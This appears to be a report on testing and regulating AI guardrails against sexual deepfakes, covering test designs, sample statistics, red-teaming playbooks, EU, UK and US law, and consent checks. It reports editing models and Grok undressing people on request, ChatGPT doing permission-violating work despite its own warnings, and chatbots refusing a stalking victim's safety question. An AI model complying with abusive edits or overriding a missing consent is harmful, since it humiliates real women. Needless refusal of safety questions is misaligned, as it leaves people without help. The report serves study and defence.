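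The argument about irreversible harm is strong for images of real people, but it doesn't justify every false alarm. A woman who asks a chatbot how to tell whether her husband is tracking her car may also suffer irreversible harm if it refuses to answer. Human review is a poor remedy for her because she needs an answer within minutes and may not want a stranger to read her question. It works better for forum posts, which a moderator can restore the next day.

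Much of the conflict comes from applying the same strictness to very different tasks. A strict filter on sexual edits to photographs of real people would block some performers, but it wouldn't affect requests to paint a Venus or explain contraception. Blocking the word "nude" in a request about a museum protects nobody. The choice is much harder when an abuser and a survivor might type the same question, as with spyware, because a rule based only on the words must either allow both or block both.

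## How guardrails are tested and what the results show

The same guardrail can pass one test and fail another because testers differ in what they request, how hard they try to get around the guardrail and what they count as a failure. Six test designs are common, and each measures something different.

| Design | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of requests | Is this system better than its rivals, or than its last version? | Abuse that the writers of the set did not think of |
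| Expert red teaming | What can a knowledgeable person get the system to do? | How often ordinary users would manage it |
| Multi-turn role-play | Does the system hold out over a whole conversation? | How many real users behave like the testers |
| Audit through the ordinary interface | Can someone without technical skill abuse the finished product? | Which layer failed, and why |
| Monitored decoy service | What do people request when nothing seems to stop them? | Whether a real guardrail would have blocked them |
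| Sampling of public outputs | How much abuse reaches the public? | Refused requests and images that stay private |

A developer can easily rerun a fixed test set after every change, but such sets are often small. The text filter *ncii guard v02* on Hugging Face screens for requests for NCII, and its model card (a document describing a model and its limits) reports a test with only 70 abusive requests. The filter missed about one in six overall and half of the requests in the hardest group. According to the card, its figures for ordinary text cover only plainly written sentences, which someone trying to evade the filter would avoid.

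A public test set also becomes less useful once developers train on it. The training data for a similar filter, *ncii light guard v01*, included some requests from public image-editing benchmarks, labelled as presumably safe, according to its model card on Hugging Face. The filter's score on those requests may reflect memorization more than an ability to classify new ones.

Expert red teamers look for failures that nobody has written down yet. A counsellor who works with stalking victims may know what a stalker would ask a chatbot, which an engineer may not. But experts choose requests they think will get past the guardrails, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often guardrails fail in ordinary use.

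In multi-turn role-play, a tester plays a character, such as a jealous husband, for a whole conversation. The measured failure rate depends heavily on whether testers count by message or by conversation. If a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 10 of 20 conversations, each ten messages long, the failure rate is 5% per message (10 of 200) but 50% per conversation. The per-conversation rate is more relevant to a woman whose husband is abusive, because he needs only one useful answer.

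An audit through the interface customers use tests all the layers together, and can also test the reporting system. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and others, in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports led to fast removals. X could evidently remove pictures quickly, so the delay came from how it handled reports of non-consensual content.

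Researchers can run a decoy service to measure what people ask for, as AI Forensics did with its editing pages on Hugging Face. The results can improve the other test designs. For example, if a tenth of a decoy's users ask for transparent clothing, about a tenth of the requests in a fixed test set should be for transparent clothing.

Sampling public outputs is the most direct way to measure the abuse that gets through, but a fair sample is hard to draw. Fontana and colleagues visited Grok's page at random times, limiting themselves to about 3,000 requests a day, and collected some 60,000 conversations. A method like this selects times at random, so a given conversation is less likely to be sampled when Grok is busy. If Grok handles 1,000 conversations a minute in the evening and 100 at dawn, a conversation at dawn is ten times as likely to be sampled. If abuse is more common in the evening,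 the sample will understate it.

### A test from start to finish

A charity testing whether an image editor will undress women should begin with a threat model, a description of the abuser it has in mind and what he can do. As in the face-swap audit, it could assume that he uses only the app's buttons and gets three attempts per photograph. It should also define failure in advance, for example as any result that shows a sexual pose or more bare skin than the original. If it waits until it has seen the pictures, it may adjust the definition to get the result it expects.

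Next, the charity needs photographs of people who don't exist. Daffalla and colleagues generated their four clothed people with the image model FLUX.2 and took the nude bodies from a website of AI-generated pornography. Four people are enough to test whether an app has any safeguard, but too few to compare groups by sex and skin tone. Ten people in each group would make 40 photographs, and the charity should keep clothing and background similar across the groups. The editor needs only clothed photographs, so the charity can avoid collecting nude ones.

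Each photograph also needs a harmless control request, such as changing the colour of a coat. The control helps testers tell whether an error message after a request to undress the woman came from a safety filter or a broken server.

| Request to undress | Control request | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Editor complies | Editor complies | Miss |
| Editor returns nothing | Editor complies | Safeguard worked |
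| Editor returns nothing | Editor returns nothing | Technical fault, so the result doesn't count |
| Editor returns nothing | Editor refuses on safety grounds | False alarm on the control, so the filter may reject this photograph whatever the request |

When an app gave an unclear error on a nude face swap, Daffalla and colleagues tried a clothed one. If the clothed swap worked, they recorded the nude one as blocked. They excluded 38 apps for technical failures. Counting those apps as safe would have lowered the share without safeguards from 70% (109 of 155) to 56% (109 of 193), although nobody had shown that any of the 38 had a working filter.

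The charity should send its requests in random order and repeat each one, since many generators give a different result each time. It should also record the date and the version of the editor. Two people should label the results independently, with the original photograph beside the edited one. They shouldn't know which company's editor made the picture, because someone who has read about Grok may judge its pictures more harshly. Removing logos and watermarks helps hide the source.

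The charity must then check how well the two labellers agree. The percentage of agreement can mislead badly when abuse is rare. Suppose each labeller marks 10 of 200 pictures as abusive, but they never choose the same picture. They disagree on 20 pictures and agree on the other 180, or 90%, which sounds good. Two people who each marked 5% at random would agree even more often:

chance agreement = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

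κ = (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

A Cohen's kappa below 0 means these labels are useless. The charity should rewrite its definitions and start labelling again. If kappa is high, a third person can settle the remaining disagreements.

Before publishing, the charity should give the company a chance to respond. Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face in advance. They also noted that the site's moderation might have changed since their audit. Because a result is valid only for the version tested, the charity should repeat the test after each major update. It should reuse the old photographs for comparison and add new ones, in case the company has adjusted its filter to the old set.

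A retest has to be fairly large to detect an improvement. If an update cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5%, the charity needs about 435 requests in each round for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. With 50 requests per round, it would expect about five misses before the update and two or three after, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### What small samples can show

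In the Hugging Face audit, seven of nine image-editing models undressed the person in the picture. That is 78%, but the rate among similar models could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The Wilson interval works better than simpler formulas when samples are small:

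(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. With p = 7/9 and n = 9, the middle of the interval is 0.695 and the margin on each side is 0.242:

0.695 ± 0.242 ≈ 45% to 94%

So the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from just under 50% to over 90%. The table gives the same calculation for other tests.

| Test | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
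|---|---|---|---|
| Image-editing models on Hugging Face | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
| Face-swap apps | 109 of 155 | 70% | 63% to 77% |
| Reuters requests to Grok, first round | 45 of 55 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| Reuters requests to Grok, second round | 29 of 43 | 67% | 53% to 80% |
| *ncii guard v02*, abusive requests | About 12 of 70 | 17% | 10% to 28% |

Even the low ends of these ranges are bad for most of the systems. The first two rows show the share of products that failed, while the others show the share of requests that one product failed to stop. The formula assumes a random sample, but none of these samples was random. Bouchaud and Semenzin took the nine highest-ranked models, so the interval is a rough guide to how these models might compare with similar ones, not an estimate for all of Hugging Face.

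The audit included only one request per model, so it is also weak evidence that the other two models are safe. If a model refuses its only test request, the 95% Wilson interval for how often it would comply runs from 0% to 79%.

A perfect score on a much larger test can also leave room for many failures. Suppose a company draws 1,000 requests at random from its traffic and finds no abusive image among the results. If the true rate of abusive images were r, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%:

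(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A rate just below 0.3% is therefore still plausible. Grok made 4.6 million images on X in 11 days, and 0.3% of those is about 13,800.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests. If the company instead writes 1,000 abusive requests of its own and the system blocks them all, the 0.3% limit applies only to abusive requests. If 3% of the 4.6 million requests were abusive, the limit would allow about 414 abusive images:

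4,600,000 × 0.03 × 0.003 ≈ 414

But that lower figure depends on the company including in its test the kinds of requests that abusers make. Swimwear featured in only 5.2% of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. A test of 1,000 bikini requests might have given Grok an excellent score that spring and missed most of the abuse.

Rewording the same request doesn't add much information either. If the 1,000 requests are 50 ideas, each written in 20 ways, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has in effect run 50 tests. Finding no failures in 50 tests is consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

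### Legal and ethical limits on testing

Testers must not create illegal images to find out whether a system can make them. In Britain, this includes AI-generated sexual images of children, even if no real child is involved. Tests of adult nudity are also risky, because an image editor asked to undress a young-looking adult may produce a body that looks like a child's. Using invented people who are clearly middle-aged makes this less likely.

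Tests that create nude images should not use real people as subjects. Even if the subjects consent, the images can leak from a research archive. Invented subjects avoid this risk, but they make the test slightly less realistic if a service treats generated faces differently from photographs.

The people who label the results need protection too. Daffalla and colleagues chose pictures of people standing alone and avoided explicit sexual acts, partly for their own wellbeing. Labellers can also start with small or blurred versions of the images, work in short sessions and stop without explaining why.

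British law has made some of this testing risky. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing child abuse images in safety tests. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy". As a result, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), developers can't find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a repair worked.

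The government first planned a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. In November 2025 it widened the plan to cover extreme pornography and NCII, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can make prohibited material. For England and Wales, the defence can cover creating a fake intimate image of an adult, requesting one and sharing an intimate photograph. Northern Ireland's list of offences includes none about intimate images of adults, but ministers can add to it.

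Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects testers only once the government has written regulations, Parliament has approved them and the government has authorised each tester. The government does not appear to have made the regulations by early December 2026. Until it does, a tester who creates a prohibited image faces much the same legal risk as before.

Who can use the scheme will depend on its details. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and the government says its own departments could also test models. The regulations may set conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology reports plans for an expert group to help protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing. Strict conditions make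 sense for material this harmful, but high fees or slow approval could leave most of the testing to the companies that make the models.

Comparable schemes in other countries are hard to find. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but this access is not a defence for creating illegal images.

The image-free checks in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* would avoid this legal risk. But they require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them on open-weight models but not on a commercial service. They also wouldn't show whether the service's other filters work.

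### UNESCO's red-teaming playbook

Many groups that support abused women have never tested an AI system. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) is a playbook for them. It grew out of an exercise in which senior diplomats and UNESCO staff tested AI models for harm to women and girls. It is written for exercises in which most participants have no technical training.

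The playbook says organisers need support from senior managers, subject experts, technical staff and a facilitator, with about one helper for every 20 participants. The people who built the model may take part, but they must not control the test. Organisers choose between a small group of experts, which suits a narrow question, and a larger public event, which is better for finding patterns across many users. The playbook recommends using an outside partner to run the testing platform if the organisers can afford one. In UNESCO's own exercise, this partner kept the participants and the model anonymous.

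Participants then test a specific question using prepared fill-in-the-blank requests. Some exercises check for bias in ordinary use, such as when a teacher asks for an assessment of a student. In others, participants imitate an attacker who wants insults about a woman journalist in several languages. In both, they replace a woman's name with a man's and compare the answers.

Swapping names is a good method, but the playbook's example shows how easily it can produce an ambiguous result. The model described David as a capable student with the potential to excel, but said that Chineme, with the same record, could grow further if she had the chance to build confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the difference as a potential gender bias. But Chineme is a Nigerian name and David is common in many countries, so the model could have reacted to her apparent origin instead. The example also gives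 only one answer for each student, and the wording might change on a second attempt. Comparing many pairs of names from the same country, with several answers for each, would address both problems.

The playbook warns that one biased answer doesn't prove that a whole system is biased. It recommends that independent annotators remove results that participants or software flagged by mistake. For large events, it suggests automatic analysis. For example, the organisers of a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 used a program that detects hate speech to analyse 164,208 messages from 17,469 conversations. Such a program will miss much of the sexism that contains no slurs. Annotators who check only the flagged messages won't find the ones it missed, so they should also read a random sample of the rest.

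Chowdhury and colleagues advise organisers to provide mental health support, send the results to the model's owner, and check after six months or a year whether anything has changed. The follow-up check is easy to skip, but without it organisers may never learn whether their work protected anyone.

### AI Forensics' automatic tester

Volunteers at an event can't keep up with the 1.5 million Spaces on Hugging Face. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe a program that automatically tests the site's image-editing Spaces. They ran it in August 2026 and found multiple Spaces that could undress the person in an uploaded picture.

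The method combines two checks. One compares the face in the original picture with the face in the result and gives a similarity score. The other looks for sexual content, either with a body-part detector such as NudeNet or with a classifier based on CLIP. A Space is a concern only if the result passes both thresholds:

possible NCII tool = same face AND sexual content

Suppose three Spaces receive the same photograph of an invented woman. The first returns a nude image of her with a face similarity of 0.85, so the program flags it. The second returns a nude image of a stranger, with a similarity of 0.2, so the program doesn't flag it. The third keeps her face and changes only her coat, so the program doesn't flag that either. A nudity detector alone would flag both of the first two images, although only the first kind could humiliate a real woman.

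The program measures what a tool can do, not whether anyone has used it for abuse. Bouchaud and Faddoul also admit that the similarity threshold is arbitrary and that a nudity detector misses other sexual edits. For example, users of their decoy pages asked for sexual poses in which the woman stayed dressed. The method doesn't work for celebrity fakes made without an uploaded photograph, because there is no original face to compare. That gap matters less on the decoy pages, where few requests involved public figures.

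Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83% (about 46) of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demonstrations that lets other software send requests to almost any page built with it. They offer this as a reply to the objection that nobody can moderate Spaces built from outsiders' code. The finding weakens the claim that Hugging Face can't search for the worst tools, but it doesn't show that the company could filter every request on the site.

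The note doesn't report how many Spaces the program tested, how many it flagged or how often it was wrong, so the program's miss rate is unknown. A Space's creator could also learn to recognise the test photograph and block only that one, so the program would need to keep using new photographs of invented people. It should also send a harmless request as a control, because a Space that is temporarily offline would otherwise look safe.

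### Gendered abuse in benchmarks and system cards

Benchmarks rarely report gendered abuse as a separate category. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, sorts its requests into 12 hazard categories, including hate, defamation, privacy, sex-related crimes and sexual content. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests resistance to attacks, has a category for harassment and bullying. Both probably include some requests involving abuse of women, but their standard scores don't show how a system handled them.

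Developers' system cards have a similar gap. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave separate scores for threatening harassment and exploitative sexual content, but not for female and male targets. Newer cards may include this comparison, though it is hard to find one from a large developer that does. The card for *ncii light guard v01* is unusual in disclosing that the filter still gives noticeably different results depending on gender, despite efforts to balance the training data, and that nobody has tested this systematically.

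*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, who found few safety benchmarks for systems that combine text and images, and few for languages other than English. They also found that the communities most affected by AI harms had too little say in safety work. A benchmark written without input from women who have experienced stalking or fake nudes is likely to miss some of the requests that worry them most.

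An overall score can hide a serious failure if a benchmark includes only a few requests of this kind. Suppose a set has 1,000 harmful requests, 50 of which ask for abuse of a particular woman. A chatbot carries out 20 of the 50 and 10 of the other 950:

overall failure rate = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

failure rate for abuse of women = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

failure rate for everything else = 10 ÷ 950 ≈ 1%

The developer could truthfully report that its chatbot refused 97% of harmful requests. Publishing the 40% figure as well would reveal the problem, but that figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 54%. Comparing results for female and male targets would take several hundred matched requests that differ only in the target's gender. Reporting separate results for harassment, stalking, false stories and sexual images would take several hundred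 such requests in each category.

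## What the law requires of developers and platforms

Laws on synthetic NCII create four kinds of duty. A company may have to keep nudification tools off the market, build safeguards into general tools that people could misuse, or remove abusive images when a victim asks. The person or company responsible may also owe the victim compensation. Which of these duties a company can carry out depends on its role. An image editor that publishes nothing has no images to take down, and a forum may have no control over the tools used to make the fakes it removes.

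| Duty | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to offer a nudification tool | Ban since 2 December 2026 | No federal ban; Minnesota's ban blocked in October | Ban promised in January 2026 |
| Safeguards in general tools | Part of the same ban | No general federal duty | Online services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content |
| Removal on request | No fixed deadline | 48 hours | 48 hours |
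| Compensation | Mainly national law | DEFIANCE Act proposed | General civil law |

### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The person must consent to that particular use of AI, so a woman who agreed to pose nude has not agreed to an AI-edited version. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material but allows red teaming where national law permits it.

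Providers, who put a system on the market or into service, can break the ban in two ways:

banned = intended for this purpose OR (foreseeable and reproducible result AND inadequate safeguards)

The second route applies only if users can get the result without "significant technical modification" of the system. The law doesn't specify how often a result must occur to count as reproducible.

Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, so generating a nude by accident doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is therefore probably outside this ban, though he may still be committing a crime under national law.

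The regulation's recitals, which explain the binding articles, list safeguards that a general image generator could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting repeated abuse and acting on reports. A developer doesn't have to use all of these, but its safeguards must suit the system, match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The law sets no maximum miss rate, but a company that counts only the requests it blocked would struggle to show that its safeguards meet this standard.

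Providers must also correct misuse they observe or that others report to them. Suppose two image editors each block 99% of requests to undress someone, and users of both discover the same simple rewording that gets through. If one company fixes the problem within days and the other leaves it for three months, the second would have a much weaker defence, even though both systems initially blocked the same share of requests.

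| Case | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs, with no check on consent | Banned because of its purpose |
| A general editor that undresses people on a plain request and has no filters | Banned because the abuse is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate |
| A general editor with strong, tested filters that sometimes fail | Allowed if the provider can show that they work and corrects misuse |
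| An editor that puts a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini | Not covered, unless the result shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity |
| A tool that changes the background of an existing nude photograph | Not covered, because it doesn't increase exposure |

The bikini exclusion is the ban's largest gap in covering the abuse that Grok made famous. The recitals limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, and exclude partial nudity that reveals none of these. Many of the January images would therefore fall outside the ban, as would edits that remove a hijab. X's own block on bikini edits went further than the new law requires. The narrow definition makes the ban easier to defend as a limit on expression, and keeps it from covering clothing shops' try-on tools that show customers in swimwear.

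The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. Most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face undressed a person on a plain request, without any technical modification. But the ban applies to AI systems, and it may be unclear whether the provider is the model's developer, the web page's author or the hosting site. According to the recitals, corrective measures should take the release strategy into account, including open-source releases. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and the gateway sites that link politicians' portraits to nudification apps.

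According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, violators can be fined up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so developers must comply before the Commission's interpretation is final.

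On the first day the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The requests are not findings that the companies broke the law.

### Bans in Minnesota and Britain

According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a Minnesota law bans AI tools that generate a realistic intimate body part that was not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, arguing that it restricts too much speech protected by the First Amendment of the US Constitution.

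Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The US Justice Department supported xAI, according to *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). The judge wrote that the state had an interest in curbing nudified images, which xAI did not dispute. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law* (2026). Neither ruling settles whether the law is constitutional.

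Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps but considers the law far too broad. Unlike the European ban, it can apply even if the person pictured consented. The European approach would probably be less vulnerable to this objection, but American courts protect speech more strongly than European courts do and might still reject it.

In January 2026 British ministers promised to make it a crime to supply tools designed for nudification, using the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It is unclear whether such a ban was in force by early December. The ban would not in itself require general image editors to have good filters. Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult is a separate offence in England and Wales, and applies to the person who does so, whatever tool they use.

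Britain's Online Safety Act places broader duties on online services. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) explain in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that services had to assess the risk of illegal content by March 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, has sent formal requests for information to two of the three sites they studied, including 4chan. Ofcom therefore has a way to act against a forum that has never made an image generator.

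### Removal within 48 hours

The American Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or fake. The act calls a fake a "digital forgery" and covers it only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic picture. The European ban has a looser test, under which a depiction can be realistic without fully matching the person's appearance. An image with a convincing body but a slightly wrong face might therefore fall under the European ban, while an American defendant could argue that it isn't a digital forgery.

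The American definition of an intimate image also centres on nudity and sexual conduct, so it generally excludes an ordinary bikini edit. The act criminalises publishing the image but not making it, so it does not cover a man who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself.

The duty on platforms began a year later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces it. Covered platforms must give people a way to request removal, and must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Platforms can easily find identical copies with hashes, but if someone makes a new fake from the same photograph, the victim has to find and report that one too.

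Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to major platforms including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Reddit. It then sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools and appeared to be violating the Take It Down Act. The warnings may help against companies that also host the results, but the act is a removal law and doesn't ban the tools in general. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per offence. If each ignored request counted as one offence, a platform that ignored 1,000 could owe about $53 million.

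The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report platforms that miss the two-day deadline. These reports can help the agency find repeat offenders, but they come too late to stop other people from copying the picture during those two days.

Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now also requires removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. They add that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, although most of this material is on small sites, many of them offshore. A deadline would help women on large networks, but it would do less on a site whose owner is anonymous and ignores court orders.

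### Compensation and the DEFIANCE Act

Fines go to the government, but the DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual digital forgeries sue the people who make, share or solicit them for damages. Under the Senate's version, courts could award $150,000, or $250,000 if the abuse was linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill failed to become law in 2024. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but the House of Representatives also had to approve it, and there was no clear sign by early December that it had.

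Even if the bill becomes law, a victim would have to identify the person responsible, and that person would need enough money to pay. The bill mainly targets the abuser and doesn't set standards for an image generator's filters. European victims may have claims under national laws on privacy or the right to one's own image, which the new ban leaves in place.

### The investigations of X and xAI

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026. Fontana and colleagues say the Commission cited the risk of manipulated sexual images, including possible child sexual abuse, from Grok's integration into the network. In early December 2026 the case was still open, and the Commission had not penalised X over Grok. An earlier fine of €120 million, in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

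The Commission can apply the new nudification ban to Grok's behaviour since 2 December, but not to images that Grok made in January. The regulation also gives the Commission the power to supervise AI systems embedded in very large platforms. That supervision starts with the platform's own risk assessment, and one question in the open case is whether X met its duty to carry one out for Grok.

Canada's privacy commissioner got further, publishing findings against both companies in June. But the commissioner cannot impose fines under the federal privacy law used in the investigation.

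In January, Ofcom opened an investigation of X, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. Ireland's data protection authority opened its own investigation of X in February. Final decisions in these cases are hard to find. An open investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

### Did the American law reduce the abuse?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three forums where people share or request synthetic NCII: 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B. They wanted to know what happened after the House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and Mr. Deepfakes closed a week later. Because the two events were so close together, the researchers treat them as one.

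Counting posts before and after wouldn't be enough, since a whole forum might be growing. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that this average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote, and then measured the gap:

effect in a given week = actual posts − posts predicted by the weighted average

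They repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the law had targeted it. On Website A, the deepfake section showed the largest change of the 27 sections, relative to its earlier fit. If the law had had no effect, the chance of that section ranking first would be 1 in 27, or about 0.037.

| Forum section | Average weekly gap in posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |
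| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose clearly in two of the five sections. The 4chan increase was large, but the p-value couldn't fall below 0.1 because there were only ten sections to compare. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86.1% were requests for synthetic NCII, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

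The researchers conclude that activity moved between sites and did not decline. That is plausible, but users leaving Mr. Deepfakes may not explain all of the growth. Mr. Deepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), while Website A alone gained 737 a week, although the sites may count posts differently and Mr. Deepfakes may have been busier near the end. Better and cheaper AI tools could also have increased the number of fakes without affecting ordinary pornography, and a synthetic control built from ordinary pornography would not remove that effect. Growth on Website A also began in March, before the House vote.

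The study is therefore good evidence that the vote and the closure did not produce a visible drop on these forums. It is weaker evidence that the law caused an increase. It can't show what the removal duty does, because the data end in September 2025, almost eight months before that duty began. The researchers found no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites.

Some users do pay attention to the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who claimed in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain. The user was wrong about sharing it, at least in England and Wales. The paper recommends stricter rules for payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services, but cautions against overly broad laws. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are less hopeful about payment restrictions because sites have often found other sources of money.

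None of this evidence measures how mainstream developers respond to the law. A law could lead every large company to improve its filters while forum users kept using models they had already downloaded. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention that Civitai tightened its policies as the American law approached, though payment processors were also pressing it to do so.

A better test would send the same requests to the same commercial editors before and after a legal deadline, from countries where the law applies and countries where it does not. If refusals rose only inside the European Union after 2 December, the ban would be the most likely cause. If they rose everywhere, the company might have adopted one policy worldwide or released a better model. The test needs results from before the deadline. Some may exist for Hugging Face, because AI Forensics ran its automatic tester there in August.

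## What a guardrail based on consent would require

The European ban depends on whether the person in the picture explicitly agreed to that use of AI, which a nudity detector can't find out. An image editor could apply such a rule by combining three conditions:

block = real person AND added sexualisation AND no valid consent

Most edits add nothing sexual, so the service could let people brighten a group photograph without asking about consent. It would need proof of consent only for the few requests that sexualise somebody. A series of small edits can also sexualise a person, so the service would have to consider earlier requests along with the current one. If it publishes the result, it would have to check again before publication.

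| Check | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Does the picture show a real person? | The uploaded picture and any record of its origin |
| Has she agreed? | A permission that she gave herself, with its purpose, end date and any withdrawal |
| Does the edit sexualise her? | The original photograph, the result and any reference pictures |
| Do earlier requests change the answer? | The whole conversation, including other users' requests |
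| Can the service publish the result? | Where it will appear and who will see it |

The weakness of this rule is that an abusive edit gets through if the service is wrong about any one of the three conditions. Suppose it recognises 95% of real people, spots 90% of sexualising edits and rejects 95% of false claims of consent. If these errors are unrelated, it blocks about 81% of the abuse:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

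Treating every realistic person as real removes one source of error and raises the figure to about 86%. But someone editing a picture of an invented person may then have to prove that the person is invented.

### Whether the person is real and has agreed

That drawback is probably worth accepting, because an "AI-generated" label is a poor guide to whether a picture shows a real person. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, asked five chatbots to review requests to use Ren's own face in a skincare advertisement. One picture was a photograph, and another was an AI-generated portrait based on it. The instructions required the person's valid permission, and there was none on file. The chatbots approved no requests until Ren added a record of each picture's origin. They then approved 5 of 15 requests to use the portrait, which the record described as AI-generated. When the record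 also named the advertiser as the owner of the file's copyright, they approved 8 of 15. Each time, they reasoned that an AI-generated picture doesn't show a real person.

Editing a woman's photograph with AI produces an AI-generated picture of her, so a service that didn't require consent for AI-generated pictures would stop protecting her at the second edit. The service could safely waive consent only for fictional people it had generated itself from a written description, without a reference photograph.

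Reading a permission correctly seems much easier. With the rule stated, Ren recorded no wrong approvals in 540 tests where the permission was missing, refused, withdrawn or for another purpose. Without the rule, the chatbots wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 such tests. Nine of the 12 were from ChatGPT, which warned about the permission each time but did the work anyway. All the pictures showed one person, and Ren supplied the permissions as plain text, so the study can't show how well a chatbot would detect a forged one.

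The hard part is getting genuine permission. The simplest method is to have users declare that everyone in the picture has agreed. This gives the company grounds to suspend users who lie, but it doesn't stop them. For edits to a picture of the user, the service could ask for a short live video and compare the faces. For pictures of someone else, it could send the request to that person's account for approval.

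A woman may approve edits to her pictures herself, but under pressure from a violent partner standing beside her. She therefore needs to be able to withdraw her approval later, from another device and without the service telling him. Withdrawal would stop new edits but couldn't delete copies he had already saved.

### Consent controls that companies have tried

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, is the best-documented attempt to make the use of a face depend on permission. Users recorded a short video of themselves and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), could keep their likeness private, share it with friends or open it to everyone. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a later version in which people could revoke access at any time and see every video that used their likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts. Being able to see these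 videos is valuable because victims of image abuse often don't know that the image exists.

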